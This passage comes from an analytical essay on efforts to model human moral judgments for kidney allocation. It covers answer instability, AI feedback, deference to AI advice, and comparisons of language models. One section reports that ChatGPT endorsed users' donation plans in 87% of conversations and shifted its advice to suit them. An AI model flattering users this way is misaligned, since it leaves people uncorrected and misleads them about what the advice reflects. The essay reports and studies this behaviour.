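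Averaging across many people reduces the problem if their changes go in both directions. It helps least when the vote is close. In the kidney exchange survey, participants split 151 to 138 over one pair of patients. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, people answered differently on another day about one time in five for the controversial pairs. If each of the 289 kidney exchange participants had that same chance of changing their answer, asking them again would reverse the majority about 28% of the time.

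### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask important questions more than once. If someone gives her settled answer 86% of the time and her mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. If she chooses one patient only 55% of the time, the majority of three will match that choice just 57% of the time. Repetition therefore reduces error when a person has a clear view, and can show that she lacks one. But it makes surveys longer, and if her view is changing, the majority may reflect what she used to think. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeated questions for difficult, high-stakes decisions, but think a single survey can be adequate when people have clear preferences.

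Another option is to let people abstain. Experiments by McElfresh and colleagues show that many people would do so, and that allowing it changes the results. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision can also greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. An abstention indicates a difficult trade-off, whereas a forced answer may be arbitrary.

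Flanigan and Si distinguish between indifference, when nothing important favours either option, and conflict, when strong reasons favour both. Someone might be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but torn about whether it hits their mother or a thousand strangers. The simulated program learned faster even when people could report that they were undecided but not why. The reason matters more when the program has to act. A lottery may be fine if people are indifferent, but people who are conflicted may want more information or a human decision.

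A system that can abstain won't necessarily copy people's indecision well. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a small number of human decisions about kidneys. The models then expressed indecision more often, but their uncertainty still didn't fully match people's.

Deliberation might help people form a view before researchers record it. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining surveys with short interviews, or using citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Their interviews show that explaining a choice can bring new considerations to mind. But they didn't question the same people again, so they can't show that deliberation makes judgments more stable. The longer response times for unstable answers also don't show that thinking is harmful, because difficult questions probably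 cause both the slow responses and the instability.

Discussion can also change people's minds for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) studies what happens when people learn how others judged a moral dilemma but not why. Changes in people's judgments were associated with both how divided the others were and how certain each side was. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot also changed people's moral judgments, although a small general effect on how severely they wanted to punish wrongdoers had disappeared two weeks later. Researchers who use deliberation would therefore need to check whether people's new views last and whether a different discussion would have led to different views.

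Finally, researchers can use models that are closer to how people reason. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, divide decisions into two stages. A person first simplifies or transforms each feature, for example by treating the number of dependents as "none" or "some". She then combines the results, perhaps by counting how many features favour each patient or adding up weighted values. The model learns the first stage separately for each person and can let one feature affect how she treats another.

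On kidney decisions, these models predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models, while keeping the rules readable. They can represent the participant who saw no difference between one child and two, and those who counted dependents only for young patients. But if the second stage only adds up values for each patient, every patient still gets a single score, so the model can't reproduce the circular choices between A, B and C. Accurate predictions also don't prove that people follow the rules a model has learned, because different rules can lead to the same choices. Researchers could show people the rules learned from their choices and ask whether they accept them, which would also give them a chance to change their minds.

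## Could such a system correct human moral judgment?

People's moral judgments are unstable, which makes them hard to model but also gives people a reason to want a model. A program that has learned someone's usual answers can point out when her answer today differs from them. In the 2015 grant, the Duke team hoped that people would discover their own mistakes this way. The program would need to model what a person thinks on reflection, but it would not need a theory of what is right.

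### A committee member at the end of a long day

Suppose a member of a hospital committee compares 50 pairs of kidney patients at home, with plenty of time, using only features that he thinks should count. A program fits a simple score to his choices. A patient gets one point for each year of life she would gain, two for each year she has waited, and three if she has young children. Months later, at the end of a long meeting, he has to choose between two patients:

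| Patient | Years gained | Years waiting | Young children | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | No | 22 |
| B | 15 | 1 | Yes | 20 |

He chooses B. Patient A is two points ahead, so the model predicts that he would choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and the program flags his decision. It also shows that B is ahead by three points for years gained and three for her children, but A is ahead by eight for time spent waiting.

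He may now notice that he overlooked the waiting times, or that he favoured B because her doctor is a friend. But he may have a good reason that is missing from the model, for example that B will soon be too ill for a transplant. Sinnott-Armstrong told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that a committee would then enter its decision so the program could learn from the case.

The value of a flag depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a person makes the choice he would make on reflection 90% of the time, the model predicts that choice 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 22% of cases, and he will be wrong in only 39% of those. For most flags to be correct, the model has to be more accurate than he is. Agreement is more informative, because it lowers the chance that he is wrong from 10% to about 2%.

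If a model has learned a person's habits, its mistakes won't be independent of that person's. Some of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation thought they themselves were biased, for example because being parents made them care more about patients' children. A model trained on such a person's choices would share the bias, so comparing the two would not reveal it. In the Templeton interviews, Schaich Borg proposes a second comparison, with the judgments of colleagues, a profession or the public. This could expose a personal bias, though not one that the whole group shares.

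### Predicting a better-informed judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the program to go beyond a person's past choices and predict what that person would decide if informed, rational and impartial. A kidney surgeon told them about a call at 3 a.m., when he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was half asleep, couldn't review their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

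This idea comes from ideal observer theory, which roughly says that we are justified in believing an act wrong if and only if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the observer's disapproval only as evidence that the act is wrong. They also cite a legal precedent from 1976, when the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it.

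Researchers would correct for ignorance by giving survey participants different amounts of information and measuring how their answers change. They would correct for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when nine are listed, confusion may be the cause. They would correct for bias by leaving out features that people reject. In the team's surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. Other features, such as a postcode, can still indicate race, so researchers would also check whether black and white patients with otherwise similar profiles have the same chance of a kidney.

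These methods work better for groups than for individuals. Suppose extra information raises the share of people who choose a certain patient from 40% to 55%. That shift is a reasonable basis for correcting a public survey, but it doesn't show whether the surgeon would have changed his mind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it can also be hard to distinguish confusion from a sensible response to a more complicated case. They call their suggestions rough and say they haven't tested all of them.

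They intend the result as advice. If the program agrees with the surgeon, he can be more confident, and if it disagrees, he has a reason to think again or ask others. The three founders' 2024 book includes the same kind of correction, and according to Ethics Unwrapped, they think help with moral decisions would be a tremendous benefit.

### A made-up assessment

In the group's main experiment on feedback, reported in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told participants that an AI had assessed their moral values. The AI didn't exist, and the assessments were assigned at random. Some participants were told that they cared about patients' life expectancy, and others that they cared about how many dependents patients had. Participants also chose which of two patients should get a kidney, where one patient always had the longer life expectancy and the other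 had more dependents.

In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read an assessment, and made the same ten choices again in a new order. The assessment had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had already settled on a rule, which was easy because one of the two patients was the same every time.

In the second study, 322 people read the assessment before making any choices. It now said that they cared *more* about one feature than about the other, and some participants had to say at once whether they agreed. The third study, with 369 people, told some groups that the assessment came from a test by "expert psychologists". The table shows how often, on average, people chose the patient with the longer life expectancy:

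| Assessment | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: life expectancy matters more to you | 56% | 45% |
| The same, followed by "do you agree?" | 56% | – |
| AI: dependents matter more to you | 40% | 42% |
| The same, followed by "do you agree?" | 49% | – |
| Psychologists: life expectancy matters more to you | – | 60% |
| Psychologists: dependents matter more to you | – | 42% |

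The AI's assessment about life expectancy moved people 11 points in the second study, a shift that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056 and 0.057 for the two groups). In the third study it moved them only 5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The psychologists' version moved them 20 points (p < 0.001). The assessment about dependents had no clear effect, whoever it came from.

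This is weak evidence that people follow an AI, and the supposed AI only described their values and never recommended a patient. When asked, about 70% of people agreed with whichever assessment they received, which is more worrying. If everyone had a firm priority and reported it correctly, the agreement rates for two opposite assessments would add up to 100%. They add up to about 140%, so something like 40% of people would have accepted either one. A committee member who approves a model of his own values may therefore be approving a wrong one.

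### Thinking again or giving in

A flag is meant to make people reflect, but they may simply defer to the program. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Of those who first read advice from ChatGPT in favour of pushing, 70% said it was right, compared with 27% of those who read advice against it. The figures did not change significantly (77% and 23%) when the researchers deleted ChatGPT's reasons and left only its verdict. Advice that participants thought came from a "moral advisor" had about the same influence.

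Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma. One of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed welcomed this, saying that a computer could do the "cold math" and spare them the guilt. This is a problem for the Duke proposal, which relies on people examining the reasons behind a flag.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons did make a difference. Its 165 participants judged moral dilemmas, some of them after hearing a supposed AI whose answers were really recordings. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, people scored 1.56 when the AI gave only answers, 1.23 when it added a sentence or two of justification, and 1.12 when they heard a unanimous group of actors instead. But the researchers had deliberately chosen answers that most people reject, so a short justification made people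 more likely to accept an unusual verdict, whether or not they had thought about it carefully.

Sinnott-Armstrong answers the worry about deference by saying that people still make the decision and the machine only checks it. In his committee example, the members reach their own view first, whereas the participants in these two experiments heard the advice before they answered. But people who judge first can still be swayed. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two trolley dilemmas and then read a language model's arguments against their answers. About a third reversed their judgment in each dilemma (32% and 37%).

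People's decisions may be harder to change when their own money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another person and £30.40 for those who had no advice. The differences weren't significant, although people rated ChatGPT as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

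One reason may be that ChatGPT endorsed what the person was planning in 87% of the conversations and never openly challenged it. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it said all 20 times to give the full £97 to charity, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70. An adviser that adapts to its users this much can't correct them. A model fitted to earlier choices has an advantage because it doesn't change during the conversation, but it loses this advantage if users can edit it whenever they disagree with it. In her slides, Schaich Borg proposes that people train and correct their models when they are calm and have time to think.

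People may also ignore the flags they need most. Liu and Moore's *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people's willingness to act on an AI's moral verdict depended partly on whether it fitted their existing beliefs. Schaich Borg told the Templeton interviewer that getting people with strong convictions to accept such feedback would be one of the biggest challenges. Even when advice influences people, the effect may not last. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, robot advisers influenced people as much as human advisers did, but people often moved back towards their first preferences when they heard a different view.

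None of these advisers used a model of the person's own earlier judgments. The studies show that people can defer too easily or hardly respond at all, but not which would happen if people learned from a program that they usually decide differently.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

Sinnott-Armstrong calls a judgment biased when it rests on factors that the person making it thinks should not affect it. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, similarly consider someone who wants to improve morally by his own values. Using a person's own values as the standard avoids imposing the designer's morality, but then the program can't help someone who sincerely believes that a patient's race should count.

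Using such a system to correct moral judgment also assumes that a person's considered view is better than their momentary one. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. A model of Huck's considered judgments would have flagged his loyalty to Jim as a lapse. The system can detect that a person's feelings and principles conflict, but the person still has to work out which is mistaken.

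The standard is harder to choose for a group. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines that people in North Carolina want a criminal record to count against a kidney patient, while people in California don't. He would let each state follow its own corrected view and learn from experience. North Carolina might discover, for example, that its rule disadvantages black patients. This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement, but the correction would then come from seeing the policy's results, after it had already disadvantaged some patients.

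### Losing the skill

If people lose moral skill, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins feared, they could also become unable to notice when an adviser is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue, without offering evidence, that these dangers are overblown, can be reduced, and matter less than the mistakes a program would prevent. Schaich Borg took the worry more seriously in the Templeton interviews, saying that people who relied on AI all the time might lose their "moral strength".

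Sinnott-Armstrong's better argument is that the committee would still judge every case, so its members would keep practising. They might also learn from the flags which mistakes they tend to make. But this only works if they reach their own view before they look at the program's answer. A busy committee could easily look for the flags first and approve everything else.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare their AI adviser to a GPS, which drivers often trust over their own instincts. But a driver can follow a GPS for years without learning the route. Drivers also discover a GPS error when they arrive at the wrong place, whereas a committee may never discover that it gave a kidney to the wrong patient.

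### A demonstration, but no trial

The team gave a small demonstration at a computer science conference, where it fitted a model to each visitor's choices and tried to predict their next choice. Sinnott-Armstrong said that the model did better than chance but not as well as the team had hoped, and that the research was nowhere near ready for practical use. The podcast Stories of Impact released a version of these interviews in September 2020.

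In slides she prepared after the 2024 book, Schaich Borg describes the tool as a "moral GPS", still in development, that people themselves design and correct. She says the group is extending the approach from kidneys to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions.

The group doesn't appear to have published a trial in which people received feedback from a real model of their own judgments. The experiment by Chan and colleagues used random feedback, which can show that people are suggestible but not that they correct mistakes. A proper trial could ask people to decide kidney cases when tired, with feedback from the model, random feedback or none, and to judge the same cases again when rested. If the tool works, the model's feedback should bring the tired decisions closer to the rested ones, and random feedback should not.

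## Do language models make the programme's method unnecessary?

Conitzer and colleagues noted in 2017 that the most natural way to describe a moral dilemma is in words. They proposed game trees and tables of features because computers couldn't yet handle such descriptions well enough. Language models now can, so anyone can type the Transplant case or a family quarrel into a chatbot and get a verdict with reasons.

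The change matters most for the general method the team wanted. A classifier for everyday cases first needed a person to rate how unfair or disloyal each act was, and a language model can now estimate that from the description. It makes the least difference to kidney allocation, because hospitals already record a patient's age and health in a form that a simple program can use.

### Verdicts from text

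A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and its developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Nobody chooses the features it responds to, so it is hard to be sure that a patient's name or postcode doesn't affect its verdict. What it has learned about age or drinking comes from millions of unidentified writers and from the people who rated its answers. It can also give reasons for a verdict, but they may not describe the calculation that produced it, whereas in the Duke kidney program the patient's score is the reason for the verdict.

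In 2023 Conitzer mentioned both learning from curated judgments in one domain and learning from very broad data. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues had combined the two in Delphi, which they presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They took a language model with 11 billion adjustable weights and trained it further on 1.7 million labelled judgments of everyday situations. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

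*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the human label 92.8% of the time on situations it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, because GPT-4 was given no labelled examples. An older model, GPT-3, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training examples, or about 1,700. This suggests that the underlying language model had probably learned most of what the task requires before it was trained on moral labels.

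*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rightly argues that Delphi can only approximate the judgments of the population that supplied its data. In their 2025 assessment, Jiang and colleagues say that the people who supplied it were mainly educated, white Americans doing paid online tasks, and that Delphi has pervasive biases and little cultural awareness. They recommend adding top-down rules to correct what a model learns from examples, which is close to the combination the Duke team had proposed.

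### The Duke questions, put to nine models

Dickerson and colleagues gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 the kidney questions that the Duke group and its collaborators had put to people. In the first test, each model judged each of 14 pairs of patients 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority. They agreed with it much less on the number of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more, but their choices differed from people's when the patients also differed in age or drinking.

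The second test used the 28 pairs from the kidney exchange experiment. Every model agreed with people about which two profiles should come first and which two last. They differed about the four in the middle, which combine youth with heavy drinking or age with light drinking:

| Ranking by total wins | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 70, light drinker, healthy | 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 70, light drinker, cancer |
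| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B | 70, light drinker, healthy | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 70, light drinker, cancer | 30, heavy drinker, cancer |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70, light drinker, healthy | 70, light drinker, cancer | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 30, heavy drinker, cancer |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 70, light drinker, healthy | 70, light drinker, cancer |

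Dickerson and colleagues conclude that only the two Gemini models in the first row fully match people's priorities, and that the DeepSeek models are too rigid because they always put age first. But this depends on ranking the profiles by total wins. If we follow the majority in each pair instead, the human participants also put every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old, which gives the same order as the DeepSeek models. The difference is that people were almost evenly split over the closest of these pairs, while the DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient.

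The models' answers showed the same lack of variety in the first test. People gave the less popular answer 17% of the time, but the models gave something other than their usual answer only 0.2% to 6% of the time. Asking one model many times is therefore a poor substitute for asking many people.

A model's consistency also did not mean that its priorities were stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they answered all the questions in one conversation, but put age first when each question came in a new conversation. A hospital using either model would have to choose one of these arrangements, and that choice would determine which patients came first.

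The third test used the pairs of patients from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The models agreed with people when one patient was better on every feature, but most models often disagreed with the majority on the controversial pairs. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours she could work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. In the models' choices, having children or drinking less also tended not to make up for serious crimes.

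When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, which people often choose, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but much less often than people do. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

### What 3,960 human choices changed

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, which means that they continued the models' training on a narrow set of examples. They used 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested the models on ten more choices from each person. For comparison, they trained two simple programs on the same choices. The table shows the percentage of choices each one predicted correctly:

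| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the language models did little better than guessing between two patients. After fine-tuning, the best of them only matched a decision tree with at most four questions. Once researchers have chosen the features and collected the answers, the language model's broad knowledge adds no measurable benefit here, and the tree is far easier to read.

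Over 60% of the fine-tuned models' coin flips were on pairs where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the pairs where the person had flipped a coin.

Another experiment bears on the Duke idea of an adviser that knows a person's values. Dickerson and colleagues showed eight of the larger language models 20 of a person's choices, each between two options, and asked them to predict that person's next 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 64%, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with the examples than without them. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices was right 77% of the time, and a small neural network 82%. On this evidence, a simple model is a better basis than a language model for telling someone that a decision doesn't fit their usual ones.

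### A patient who is to blame

Results on indecision differ for newer models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) reported on 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It used scenarios that Lok Chan and others in the Duke group had tested on people. In each, two patients are identical, except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. That patient has stopped and has the same prospects as the other.

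Among people, 68% gave the kidney to the patient with no such history, 3% gave it to the other patient, and the rest wanted to decide randomly. The models chose to decide randomly 83% of the time. They also agreed more strongly than people did that deciding on the basis of the patient's past behaviour would be unfair (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models rate patients' responsibility much as people do, but don't use it to decide who gets the kidney. In a separate set of scenarios, models and people did rate patients' responsibility for their behaviour almost identically (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But in the scenarios that involved allocating the kidney, the models rated the patient as less responsible for the kidney failure than people did (3.9 against 5.2 out of 7).

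Much of that difference comes from versions in which the patient couldn't easily have known about the risk, which lowered the models' ratings sharply but hardly affected people's. When the patient had known, the models' average rose to 5.1, close to the human average, but the models still chose the patient with no such history only 24% of the time. So the gap between judging and allocating remains even when the models' judgments are similar to people's.

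Five of the models still chose the third option 74% of the time when it was worded as "flip a coin", so wording doesn't explain the contrast with the earlier study. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the cases. Patients in the earlier study differed in age, health or dependents, which gave the models an accepted reason to choose between them, while the patients here differed only in blame.

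A lottery is a defensible policy, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that people's answers are better. But the models didn't all favour a lottery. In a follow-up that asked for reasons, GPT-5.5 chose randomly every time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini only 41%. In the main test, Llama 4 Scout never chose randomly and almost always favoured the patient with no history of harmful behaviour. If a hospital left the question to a language model, its choice of supplier would in effect set its policy. The hospital also couldn't say whose judgment the model's answer represented, whereas it could defend a survey result by pointing to the people it had asked.

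The models' stated reasons were at least consistent with their answers. In 279 cases in the follow-up, a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of these, its text acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This is some evidence that the models consider blame and then set it aside. But it doesn't establish what caused the choices, because the researchers sorted the texts mainly by keywords, and the two GPT models' texts were explanations written for the reader.

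### Competence across domains

The same study contains some of the best evidence that general models can do what the Duke team hoped for in 2017. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the scenarios with lung cancer and hip replacement. The models again mostly chose randomly, and their judgments followed the facts of each case, even though they weren't given a separate variable for whether smoking had caused the illness. They rated a smoker's responsibility for the disease at 3.8 out of 5 for kidney failure and 3.6 for lung cancer, but 1.8 for a worn hip, which smoking hadn't caused.

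*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested moral reasoning more broadly. Six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 moral scenarios from earlier research. They identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and listed what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. They rated no model significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o significantly better on four. The researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario, which makes the result impressive, although raters may have been partly rewarding fluent writing.

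These scenarios contained little besides the morally relevant facts, and the models may have been trained on them. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote new ones that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. All six models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But even a model that sometimes misses a relevant fact can consider facts that a classifier with fixed features can't. For example, the Duke kidney program has no way to take into account that a hospital had promised the kidney to someone.

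### What a kidney exchange would still need

An exchange gains little from this flexibility because its matching program needs fixed scores. A language model could supply them, but once the exchange had agreed on a table of scores, it would no longer need the model. A model's answers can also change with the way questions are presented, which shouldn't affect a patient's place in the queue. Hosseini and colleagues found that the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64% when they gave the models each question separately.

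A language model is also harder to inspect than a published table of scores, which lets a patient see what counted against her and object to it. Conitzer pointed out in 2023 that people can at least audit an AI system by testing it on many inputs. An audit of a language model, however, covers only the version and the wording tested. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes the difficulty with Delphi, which the researchers could study only by sending it questions and working out which moral theory the answers resembled.

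Language models could still improve how an exchange produces its table. The Duke researchers sorted survey suggestions by hand and interviewed few people. An exchange could use a language model to sort thousands of suggestions or to interview each respondent about the reasons for her choices. It would then have more detailed answers from a known group of people, and its staff could check the resulting features before a simple program used them. This works only where people can agree on a short list of features in advance. Nobody has such a list for quarrels between friends or for most broken promises, so in those cases a general language model is more useful than anything the Duke team built.
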